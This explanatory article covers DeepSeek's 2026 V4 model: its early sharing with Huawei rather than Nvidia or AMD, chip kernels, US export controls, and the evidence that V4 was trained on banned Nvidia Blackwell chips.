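# DeepSeek V4 and Huawei: a Chinese AI model withheld from Nvidia and AMD before its 2026 release

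## DeepSeek, AI chips and US export controls before February 2026

DeepSeek V4 is a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026. Two months earlier, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had let Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers work with the unreleased model for several weeks but had not shown it to Nvidia or AMD, the two main American makers of AI chips. The value of this head start depends on how a model and a chip work together, and its political meaning depends on which American chips a Chinese company could lawfully buy that winter.

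### DeepSeek from 2023 to 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015, funded and owned the company. Liang had started buying Nvidia chips in bulk by 2021 and reportedly obtained 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek keeps its training data private but releases its main models with open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does) and run the models on their own machines.

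Two releases made DeepSeek famous. The first was V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that time, 2.664 million hours, went to pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, took about 5,000 hours. The famous dollar figure excludes all earlier research and trial runs. It also reflects the price of renting the cluster for two months, which is much less than the cost of owning one.

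DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company had trained V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, until it worked through problems at length before replying. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to train.

A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%, which wiped out $589 billion of market value. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (Investing.com, 2025) reported that no company had ever lost so much in a day. Broadcom fell over 19%, and the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15% (Fortune, 2025). Investors doubted that the industry needed all the hardware it was buying if a good model needed so little. Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test-time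 scaling", in which a model improves by computing for longer over each answer. If so, reasoning models would need more chips.

For the rest of 2025, DeepSeek updated V3 instead of replacing it. It released V3.1 in August, the experimental V3.2-Exp on 29 September and V3.2 on 1 December. V4 was to be its first full new generation since December 2024. DeepSeek's attempt in 2025 to train a model on Huawei's chips reportedly failed.

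### How a model uses its chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), and Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). Training computes a model's parameters from data and can require thousands of accelerators for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A chip can be good at inference and poor at training, and a company can train a model on one make of chip and serve it on another. A model that "runs on" Huawei hardware may therefore have been trained on other chips.

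Inference on a model of this size also takes many GPUs. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on H800s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running the same models on Huawei's Ascend chips. It used units of 32 GPUs for "prefill", in which the model reads the user's whole prompt at once, and units of 144 for "decode", in which the model produces the answer one token at a time.

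Part of the reason is storage. V3 has 671 billion parameters. In a 16-bit number format, each takes two bytes, so the model needs 1,342 gigabytes, or the memory of seventeen H800s. In an 8-bit format (FP8) it fits on nine, and in a 4-bit format (FP4) it would fit on five. Using fewer bits saves memory but reduces precision, and it saves time only on chips whose circuits handle the format directly. DeepSeek trained V3 with FP8 arithmetic and described this as the first proof that the method works on a model that large.

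V3 uses only 37 billion of those parameters for any one token, which *Assembly of Experts* (2025) puts at about an eighteenth of the model. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the router scores 256 experts, keeps the eight best and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. One further expert processes every token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires, but the model needs enough memory for all its parameters because the next token may use any expert.

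This design puts heavy demands on the links between chips. The experts sit on different accelerators, so the data for each token must cross the network and come back at each layer, and the other accelerators must wait for any whose expert is in heavy use. During training, DeepSeek adjusted the router at every step to make it less likely to choose overloaded experts and more likely to choose idle ones. It also wrote its own communication programs for NVLink and InfiniBand, the two kinds of link that joined its Nvidia chips, but such software does not carry over to a Huawei machine.

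DeepSeek V3's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens. As the model writes, it stores a record of every earlier token, called the KV cache, and uses it to produce the next one. Long documents therefore take up a lot of memory, and much of the running time goes to moving data rather than doing arithmetic. DeepSeek's models compress the cache, by up to 93.3% according to the CloudMatrix384 paper. Storing the cache in an 8-bit format also helps. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025), written by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, estimates that this almost doubles the number of tokens the cache can hold and halves the memory traffic.

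### Kernels and early access

Running a model's downloaded weights requires software that tells a particular chip how to compute with them. The smallest pieces of this software are kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Programmers usually write each kernel for one type of chip. For Nvidia's GPUs they use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. For Huawei's Ascend accelerators they use its counterpart, CANN, with a kernel language called AscendC. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a test of AI-written kernels, includes code in both languages for the simple task of adding two lists of numbers. In CUDA, the programmer mainly assigns each parallel thread a pair of numbers to add. In AscendC, which exposes three kinds of computing unit, the programmer manages data transfers and work queues.

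A new model often contains operations that nobody has yet tuned for a given chip. The chip may then fail to run the model, or fall back on general-purpose routines that leave much of its capacity idle. According to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on generating Ascend kernels automatically, an accelerator reaches its advertised speed only when every operation in the model has an efficient kernel tuned to the hardware. Tuning can be slow even on the best-supported chips. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. According to *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write CUDA, it took two years to get an efficient version for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800.

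Kernels are harder to write for Huawei's Ascend chips than for Nvidia's. *AscendCraft* (2026) lists the obstacles: strict rules on how data must line up in memory, complicated synchronisation between different kinds of computing units, and far fewer public examples to learn from. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) gives one measure of how much the shortage of examples matters. On simple single-operation tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, allowed four tries, produced a correct kernel 92% of the time in Nvidia's CUDA and 14% of the time in Huawei's AscendC. Huawei's own engineers know their hardware far better than GPT-5.2 did, but the result is decent evidence of how little information outsiders had, and so of how much of the work Huawei had to do itself.

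V3.2-Exp introduced sparse attention, in which a small component called the indexer selects which earlier tokens the model uses, and the model ignores the rest. To support this, the team behind vLLM, another program for serving models, had to handle prefill and decode separately for the indexer, track different cache layouts and add new CUDA kernels for both the indexer and the attention step. DeepSeek (2025) published its kernels in two versions, a fast one in CUDA and a more readable one in TileLang, a language that can be compiled for more than one make of chip.

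DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had first-day support on accelerators from the Chinese chipmakers Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. First-day support means that the software works on the day of release, not that it runs fast. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company in Shenzhen, makes the Ascend family of chips, whose main product at the time was the 910C. Cambricon Technologies, in Beijing, is a much smaller company that specialises in AI chips. American hardware also had a place in the release. LMSYS thanked both Nvidia and AMD for providing machines for its work on the model.

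Developers typically give Nvidia and AMD a major model before its release, Reuters reported, so that it runs efficiently on the chips most customers own. Chipmakers need the time to write kernels, the code that carries out a model's operations on their chips. For an open-weight model, early access gives only a temporary advantage, because every chipmaker can download the weights on release day and start work. Withholding V4 could put Nvidia and AMD a few weeks behind in tuning while reviewers and customers were making their first comparisons.

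On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a US congressional committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about documents he had obtained from Nvidia. He said they showed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains". The documents cover 2024, according to Reuters' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. In the statement Reuters printed, Nvidia disputed the link to China's military but not the help. The letter's evidence on training is weaker than it sounds, because its two quotations, about "optimized co-design" and about 2.788 million H800 hours, match DeepSeek's public technical report word for word. They show that Nvidia's staff had read the report, but leave unclear what its engineers did. Moolenaar also wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek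 as a customer deserving "standard technical support".

### What Washington allowed and what Beijing let in

The US had changed its export rules almost every year. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), filed on the day of the Reuters story about V4, lists the changes. In August 2022 the US government restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there until new rules in October 2023 covered it too. The 2023 rules also apply to the B200 and GB200, which are part of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia then offered China the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

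The US government relented in August 2025 and licensed some H20 sales, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from them. By then the obstacle was Chinese officials, who had publicly asked whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied, and who blocked purchases in practice from around August, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. AMD did better with its own inference chip, the MI308, reporting about $390 million of sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. It expected only about $100 million in the next quarter because further licences were uncertain, according to Gairola (2026), *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Company Is Not Forecasting Any China AI*.

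The H200 was a bigger concession. It is a Hopper chip with roughly six times the performance of the H20, and Reuters described it as far more efficient than Huawei's 910C for training large models. Until January 2026, American officials' default was to refuse any licence to sell it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a score that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it works on. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

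The conditions capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker had shipped to American customers. They also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. Because the H200s had to enter the United States for inspection, they also incurred a 25% import tariff. Chips above the performance limits, including Blackwell data-centre chips, remained subject to the presumption of refusal.

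Beijing's response was unclear. In the week the rule appeared, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country, and other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. The Decoder reported that the government was also considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to buy a certain share of Chinese chips as well.

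Two weeks later China had eased its position. According to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, Chinese ministries had approved DeepSeek as a buyer, and had also approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent of more than 400,000 H200s between them. The state planning agency was still writing the conditions, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had heard nothing of the approvals for the three larger firms. In February the US government licensed small shipments to specific Chinese customers, whom Nvidia did not name. In its annual report, filed on 25 February, Nvidia said it had earned nothing from the H200 programme, did not know whether China would admit the chips, and was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

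## The Reuters report: V4 shown to Huawei, not to Nvidia or AMD

Reuters published its story on 25 February 2026, the day Nvidia filed that annual report. The main claims come from two people whom Reuters described only as familiar with the matter. They said DeepSeek had not shown V4 to American chipmakers for tuning but had given early access to "domestic suppliers, including Huawei Technologies", who got a head start of several weeks.

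Reuters did not say where the two sources worked, so it is unclear how much each knew first-hand. Someone at Nvidia, for example, would know that Nvidia had received nothing, but would know only second-hand what Huawei had received. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond. Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek had made the decision.

The "several weeks" turned out to be an underestimate. Observers had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year on 17 February, so the launch was already late when the story appeared, and DeepSeek took another two months to release the model. If Nvidia and AMD also received nothing in March and April, Huawei's head start was closer to three months.

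Chinese chipmakers had also been ready for V3.2-Exp on the day of its release. But with V4, DeepSeek no longer gave Nvidia and AMD early access, which Reuters called a break from standard industry practice.

In the same story, a senior Trump administration official claimed that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in apparent violation of export controls. That allegation has a different source from the early-access claims, and either could be true without the other.

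### What later retellings added

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Expected This Week as China's Flagship AI Model Returns* credits Reuters with reporting that DeepSeek had shared V4 with Huawei and Cambricon, but Reuters named only Huawei. The Financial Times named Cambricon a few days later, reporting that DeepSeek had worked with both firms to optimise V4 for their latest hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). DeepSeek, Huawei and Cambricon did not immediately comment on the Financial Times report.

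Other additions concerned motive. The headline of Li's *DeepSeek shuts out Nvidia, AMD in V4 move* tied the decision to "US chip tensions", although Reuters had found no reason for it. PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access* attributed the idea of a Chinese government strategy to "some analysts", but Reuters had quoted only one. PC Gamer also wrongly wrote that the Chinese firms had several weeks to optimise their processors for the model. Several weeks is too short to redesign a chip, and Reuters had described the firms as tuning the software for their processors.

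The most misleading change was from "withheld" to "blocked". Aigazine's *DeepSeek Blocks Nvidia, AMD From New AI Model* said DeepSeek had "blocked" the two companies from accessing V4, but Reuters reported only that they had no early access. DeepSeek released V4's weights in April under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone, including Nvidia and AMD, use and modify the model.

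*DeepSeek Favors Domestic Chips for V4 Launch, Sidelining U.S. Giants* made a smaller change by calling the Chinese firms' early access "exclusive". Reuters' sources had spoken about chipmakers and had not ruled out early access for others, such as the independent developers whose software runs models on Nvidia's chips.

### What April confirmed

Huawei confirmed its role on 24 April, hours after the release. It credited "close technical collaboration" for V4's support across its whole line of Ascend supernodes, which use fast links to make many Ascend chips work as one machine. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* quotes the statement from Reuters. Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reports that Huawei also said in a livestream that day that inference had "significantly improved" because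 the two companies had worked together before the release. Huawei had an obvious interest in advertising the partnership, but its account amounts to an on-the-record admission of early access.

In early April, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, an American technology news site. The report cited two people close to DeepSeek, who said the company had spent the past few months working with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of the model's underlying code and test it.

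Other Chinese chipmakers also supported V4 on release day. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads alongside Huawei. This fits the plural "suppliers" in the February story, but it is weaker evidence than Huawei's statement because first-day support can be rudimentary.

The evidence that DeepSeek left out the Americans is thinner. The Information also reported that Nvidia had received no early access and that only Chinese chip companies had, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*. That makes two news organisations, though their unnamed sources may overlap. The second report covers AMD only by implication. (The Decoder's word "entirely" is another embellishment: The Information wrote that V4 would be "able to run" on Huawei's latest chips.)

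Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closest to addressing it in an April interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, about a week before the release. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). He was speaking hypothetically, and his words in Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026) are "Suppose it optimized for Huawei." Reuters had reported seven weeks earlier that DeepSeek was giving Huawei time to optimize the model for its chips.

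After the release, Nvidia published a post on running V4 on its chips that does not mention early access. The post directs developers to instructions from the SGLang and vLLM teams, and for one of its performance charts, Nvidia's team used vLLM's launch-day setup unmodified. If Nvidia had been tuning V4 for weeks, it would probably have had results from that work to publish.

Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, initially failed on V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traced the failure to a single kernel. It was written for internal token representations 4,096 numbers wide, but V4-Pro's are 7,168 wide. A safety check caught the mismatch and stopped the program. When Nvidia's engineers removed the check, the program ran but produced invalid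 text. More than a week passed before SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. AMD's software was barely usable on the first day.

One would expect these failures if neither company had seen the model, but they do not prove it, because launch-day software often has bugs even when engineers have had time to prepare. Nvidia and the vLLM team also delivered a setup for Nvidia's large GB200 systems very quickly, which suggests that Nvidia's engineers either work fast or had some warning.

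DeepSeek did help developers of software for American chips. In LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), the SGLang developers thanked DeepSeek for "the Day-0 collaboration" and announced support for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, AMD's chips and NPUs. The vLLM team, whose first version mainly targeted Nvidia GPUs, thanked DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support". Both teams probably needed some advance information to support such an unusual model at launch. So DeepSeek seems to have withheld early access from Nvidia and AMD as companies while making sure that V4 would work on at least Nvidia's chips.

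### Why DeepSeek might have done it

DeepSeek's reason for helping Huawei early is clearer than its reason for sending nothing to Nvidia and AMD, since sharing a copy with them would have taken little effort.

Reuters quoted Ben Bajarin, the chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies, who thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to "keep U.S. hardware and models disadvantaged" in China. This would explain why DeepSeek showed V4 to Huawei and withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. But neither of Reuters' sources reported an instruction from the government. A month earlier, Chinese ministries had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's H200s, and in April DeepSeek published a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips along with the model. Neither fits well with an effort to put American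 hardware at a disadvantage.

In a milder and more plausible version, DeepSeek was under pressure to favour Chinese suppliers, but nobody asked it to harm American ones. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) described "external and internal pressure" to build a fully domestic Chinese system of chips and software. Such pressure explains the work with Huawei but not why DeepSeek did not also send the model to Nvidia.

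DeepSeek's need for computing power is much better documented. Shan and Patel describe a partnership in which DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips. DeepSeek's launch announcement supports their account. Chow and Chen reported that DeepSeek used it to warn that V4's throughput, the total amount of text it could produce for all users, would be limited until Huawei's Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped in volume in the second half of the year. Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek served part of its official API, the paid service for developers, on Huawei chips from the first day. Meanwhile, disagreements over terms in both countries were still holding up H200 shipments.

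DeepSeek's customers also needed V4 to run well on Huawei's chips. According to The Information, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before the launch because they wanted to sell V4 through their cloud services. The partnership continued after the launch, and by October DeepSeek was helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. All this makes a strong case that DeepSeek needed Huawei, but it also doesn't explain why DeepSeek excluded Nvidia.

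DeepSeek may have kept V4 from Nvidia's engineers to hide its use of American chips, but it planned to publish the weights anyway, so this would have delayed their scrutiny by a few months at most. The American official who made the Blackwell allegation also told Reuters that DeepSeek might remove technical signs of American chips from the model and claim to have trained it on Huawei's. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported numerical patterns matching Blackwell hardware in the published weights of V4-Flash, the smaller model. DeepSeek had also released V4 with its experts' weights in FP4, a format that Blackwell handles directly and Hopper does not. If DeepSeek had wanted to hide its familiarity with Blackwell, it would have had reason to avoid both that format and the Blackwell kernel.

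The most mundane explanation is that DeepSeek spent its time on the chips that needed the most work. It knew from experience that Huawei's chips are hard to program. *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025) relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on them in 2025 had delayed a release. The early access in 2026 was mostly for inference rather than training, but DeepSeek would have learned from that failure to start on Huawei's software early. It needed less outside help with Nvidia's chips, because it writes many of its own kernels for them and the SGLang and vLLM teams could do the rest. On release day, both programs ran V4 on Nvidia's chips without major trouble.

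This explanation works less well for AMD, whose software did need the time. Perhaps DeepSeek cared little about AMD, which plays a much smaller role in AI computing than Nvidia.

Politics may also have made contact with Nvidia awkward for DeepSeek, even without an order from Beijing. Moolenaar had published his complaint about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek on 28 January, around the time Nvidia might have expected to receive V4. Further joint engineering would have given the committee more to criticize. This explanation fits the timing, but it is only a guess, and no source reports that the complaint influenced either company.

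On balance, the need for capacity and the difficulty of the port are enough to explain why DeepSeek gave Huawei the model early. Its reason for not giving Nvidia and AMD early access is still unknown, but most likely DeepSeek had little to gain from their help and some political reason to avoid it.

### How much Nvidia and AMD stood to lose

Bajarin told Reuters that the commercial effect on Nvidia and AMD would be "minimal" because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models and use them mainly as benchmarks. He also said AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks", so the two companies could catch up quickly. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly said the decision might be "more symbolic than significant".

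The first reason is difficult to check. Reuters noted that since January 2025 people had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But a download may be a student's experiment or an automated test, and the figure doesn't show how many businesses serve customers with the models. In China, where DeepSeek matters most, Nvidia already had almost no data-centre sales to lose.

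Bajarin's second reason held up well. Nvidia's chips could run V4 on the first day through SGLang and vLLM, and AMD's engineers turned a nearly useless first version for their chips into a competitive one in about a month. The coding tools also favour Nvidia, since they are much better at writing CUDA than Huawei's AscendC. The delay did hurt AMD in one respect. SemiAnalysis published its first measurements of V4 on AMD's chips under the heading "Disappointment", and first impressions matter if DeepSeek's models serve mainly as benchmarks.

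In the podcast, Huang feared a slower change than lost sales, in which developers would start designing models around Huawei's architecture and the best Chinese models would run best on Chinese chips. A few weeks of early access could not cause that alone, but years of joint engineering might, and Bajarin's estimate did not cover that possibility.

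## The US claim that DeepSeek trained on banned Nvidia chips

On 23 February 2026, two days before the early-access story, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, despite the US ban on sending them to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the unnamed official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. Reuters added on 25 February that the official also expected DeepSeek to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips.

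The official gave no evidence and declined to say how the US government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

The same official made a separate accusation that DeepSeek had probably used distillation, which means training a model with the help of another model's output, on systems from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek describes distillation in V4's technical report, but from its own specialist models.

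### The earlier smuggling report

The Blackwell allegation was already more than two months old. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of chips at several thousand. According to its unnamed sources, as summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers had the chips installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After server companies had inspected the installations, they said, the smugglers took them apart and shipped the chips to China. Nvidia replied that this "seems far-fetched" but that it followed up every tip, according to ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

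Reuters may have given the official's account too much weight by presenting it as the US government's confirmation of The Information's story. The official would not say where the information came from, so the government may have had its own intelligence or may have relied on the same sources as The Information. The claim was also politically useful, because the administration was still deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s.

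Another US official, a senior one at the State Department, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to get advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. If true, this shows that DeepSeek was willing to break the rules, but not that it got the chips.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

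DeepSeek had published the chip type, cluster size and hours of training for V3. Its technical report on the new model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives none of these in its account of the training, though it gives many other details, including the learning rates, batch sizes and amount of text (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash).

DeepSeek's silence fits the official's expectation that the company would hide its use of American chips. But the silence would also make sense if DeepSeek had used only legally bought chips, because it had little to gain from advertising its use of Nvidia chips while Beijing was pushing Chinese hardware.

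The prediction about Huawei was wrong. DeepSeek did not claim to have trained V4 on Huawei's chips, although Huawei made a more limited statement about V4-Flash. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates a passage of DeepSeek's launch announcement that mentions the Ascend 950 only as future capacity for serving V4-Pro. DeepSeek expected that capacity to lower the price.

In the technical report, DeepSeek says it validated one kernel on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs. The kernel lets chips exchange data between experts while they compute. DeepSeek reports that the kernel made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, but gives no figure for pre-training. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version. The report is good evidence that DeepSeek had code running on Ascend chips, but it doesn't show that those chips trained V4.

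Other details in the report suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. It built V4's training software on V3's, which had run on Nvidia H800s. It also checked its TileLang kernels against handwritten CUDA kernels and could make their results match bit for bit.

The best clue that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips concerns the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and is part of training but not inference. DeepSeek wanted its training runs to be exactly repeatable, so it gave each "SM" a separate buffer for adding up its results. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processing unit in its GPUs. A team training mainly on Ascend chips would have had little reason to solve this problem on Nvidia chips.

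ChinaTalk also concludes that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though elsewhere in the article it says only that DeepSeek "probably" did. It describes DeepSeek as limited to old Hopper chips, unlike Chinese labs that relied on smuggled chips or on Nvidia computing power abroad. It does not support the official's claim about Blackwell chips.

DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Hopper chips. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By this measure, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, and V4-Flash, with 13 billion, together needed about 3.7 times as much compute as V3. At the efficiency of V3's pre-training, that would take about 10 million H800 hours, or 200 days on a cluster the size of V3's. This crude estimate ignores failed runs, post-training and V4's new form of attention. But DeepSeek had sixteen months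 between the releases of V3 and V4, so V4's size is not evidence that it was trained on Blackwell chips.

V4's use of FP4, which suits Blackwell better than Hopper, is weak evidence too. DeepSeek introduced the format only in post-training, when it rounded the experts' weights so the model would learn to work with less precise numbers. Engineers can simulate that rounding on older chips. FP4 also suits Huawei's Ascend 950, and a Chinese blogger quoted by ChinaTalk took it as a sign that DeepSeek was preparing V4 for Chinese hardware.

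### The traces in V4's weights

Much better evidence of training on Blackwell chips appeared on 12 November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published its analysis of Chinese models' weights. Unemployment Labs is a non-profit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

The method relies on the random numbers assigned to a model's weights before training. A program calculates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and a GPU divides the work among parallel threads. The number of threads depends on the type of chip, so the same seed can produce different values on a Hopper and a Blackwell. Training then changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original values. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces and searched for the seed and hardware configuration that best reproduced them.

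The group matched V4-Flash to a Blackwell and confirmed the match on a physical chip. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. This difference makes the result more convincing, because a faulty method might have matched every model to Blackwell.

Still, the match shows only which kind of chip created the initial weights, so DeepSeek could in principle have created them on one Blackwell and trained the model on thousands of Hoppers. This would be odd, since developers normally set up a model on the machines that will train it, but Unemployment Labs itself says its evidence supports Blackwell training without proving it. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, adds that the finding depends on a single inferred number, the thread count, and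 that the group ruled out an AMD chip for only one of the models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* omits this caution and describes the technique as identifying the GPUs that did the training.

The weights also can't show where the chips were. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which avoided the need to import them. The US government tightened its rules on such access on 19 November 2026, almost seven months after V4's release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad, the official named the right chip but was wrong to place it in Inner Mongolia, and may have been wrong that anyone had broken the law.

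DeepSeek probably used Blackwells to train at least V4-Flash. The evidence for smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia is much weaker because it still depends on unnamed sources. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American hardware, as the official predicted, it missed some, possibly because it didn't know anyone could recover them.

### What records and inspections could show

Shipping and purchase records could show whether the chips reached China. A Shanghai case with no reported link to DeepSeek illustrates how. In November 2026, Bloomberg found documents placing Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre there (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). One company had used a GB300 NVL72, a rack of Nvidia's most powerful chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in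 a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the loan filing included the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg traced to the manufacturer through a public warranty database.

A similar filing for a rack in Inner Mongolia would be strong evidence that Blackwells were there, but it would not show when they arrived or what DeepSeek computed on them. Nvidia's sales records might be less useful. If The Information's account is right, they would show a legal sale to a foreign data centre, and the illegal part would have come later.

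An inspection could find the chips. In June 2025, for example, US Commerce Department agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to check how it was using its chips. Beijing would be very unlikely to allow such a visit to DeepSeek. Even if it did, DeepSeek could have moved the chips since V4's training, and any chips found there might have arrived afterwards. The inspectors would also need the machines' logs, which would record which chips were used in the training run.

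The Shanghai documents make the official's claim more plausible because they show that large Blackwell systems can reach China despite the ban. Nvidia's position has also shifted since it called the DeepSeek smuggling story far-fetched. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

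### No public charge or listing

By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly charged DeepSeek over the chips or placed it on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to firms on that list, and officials usually refuse it.

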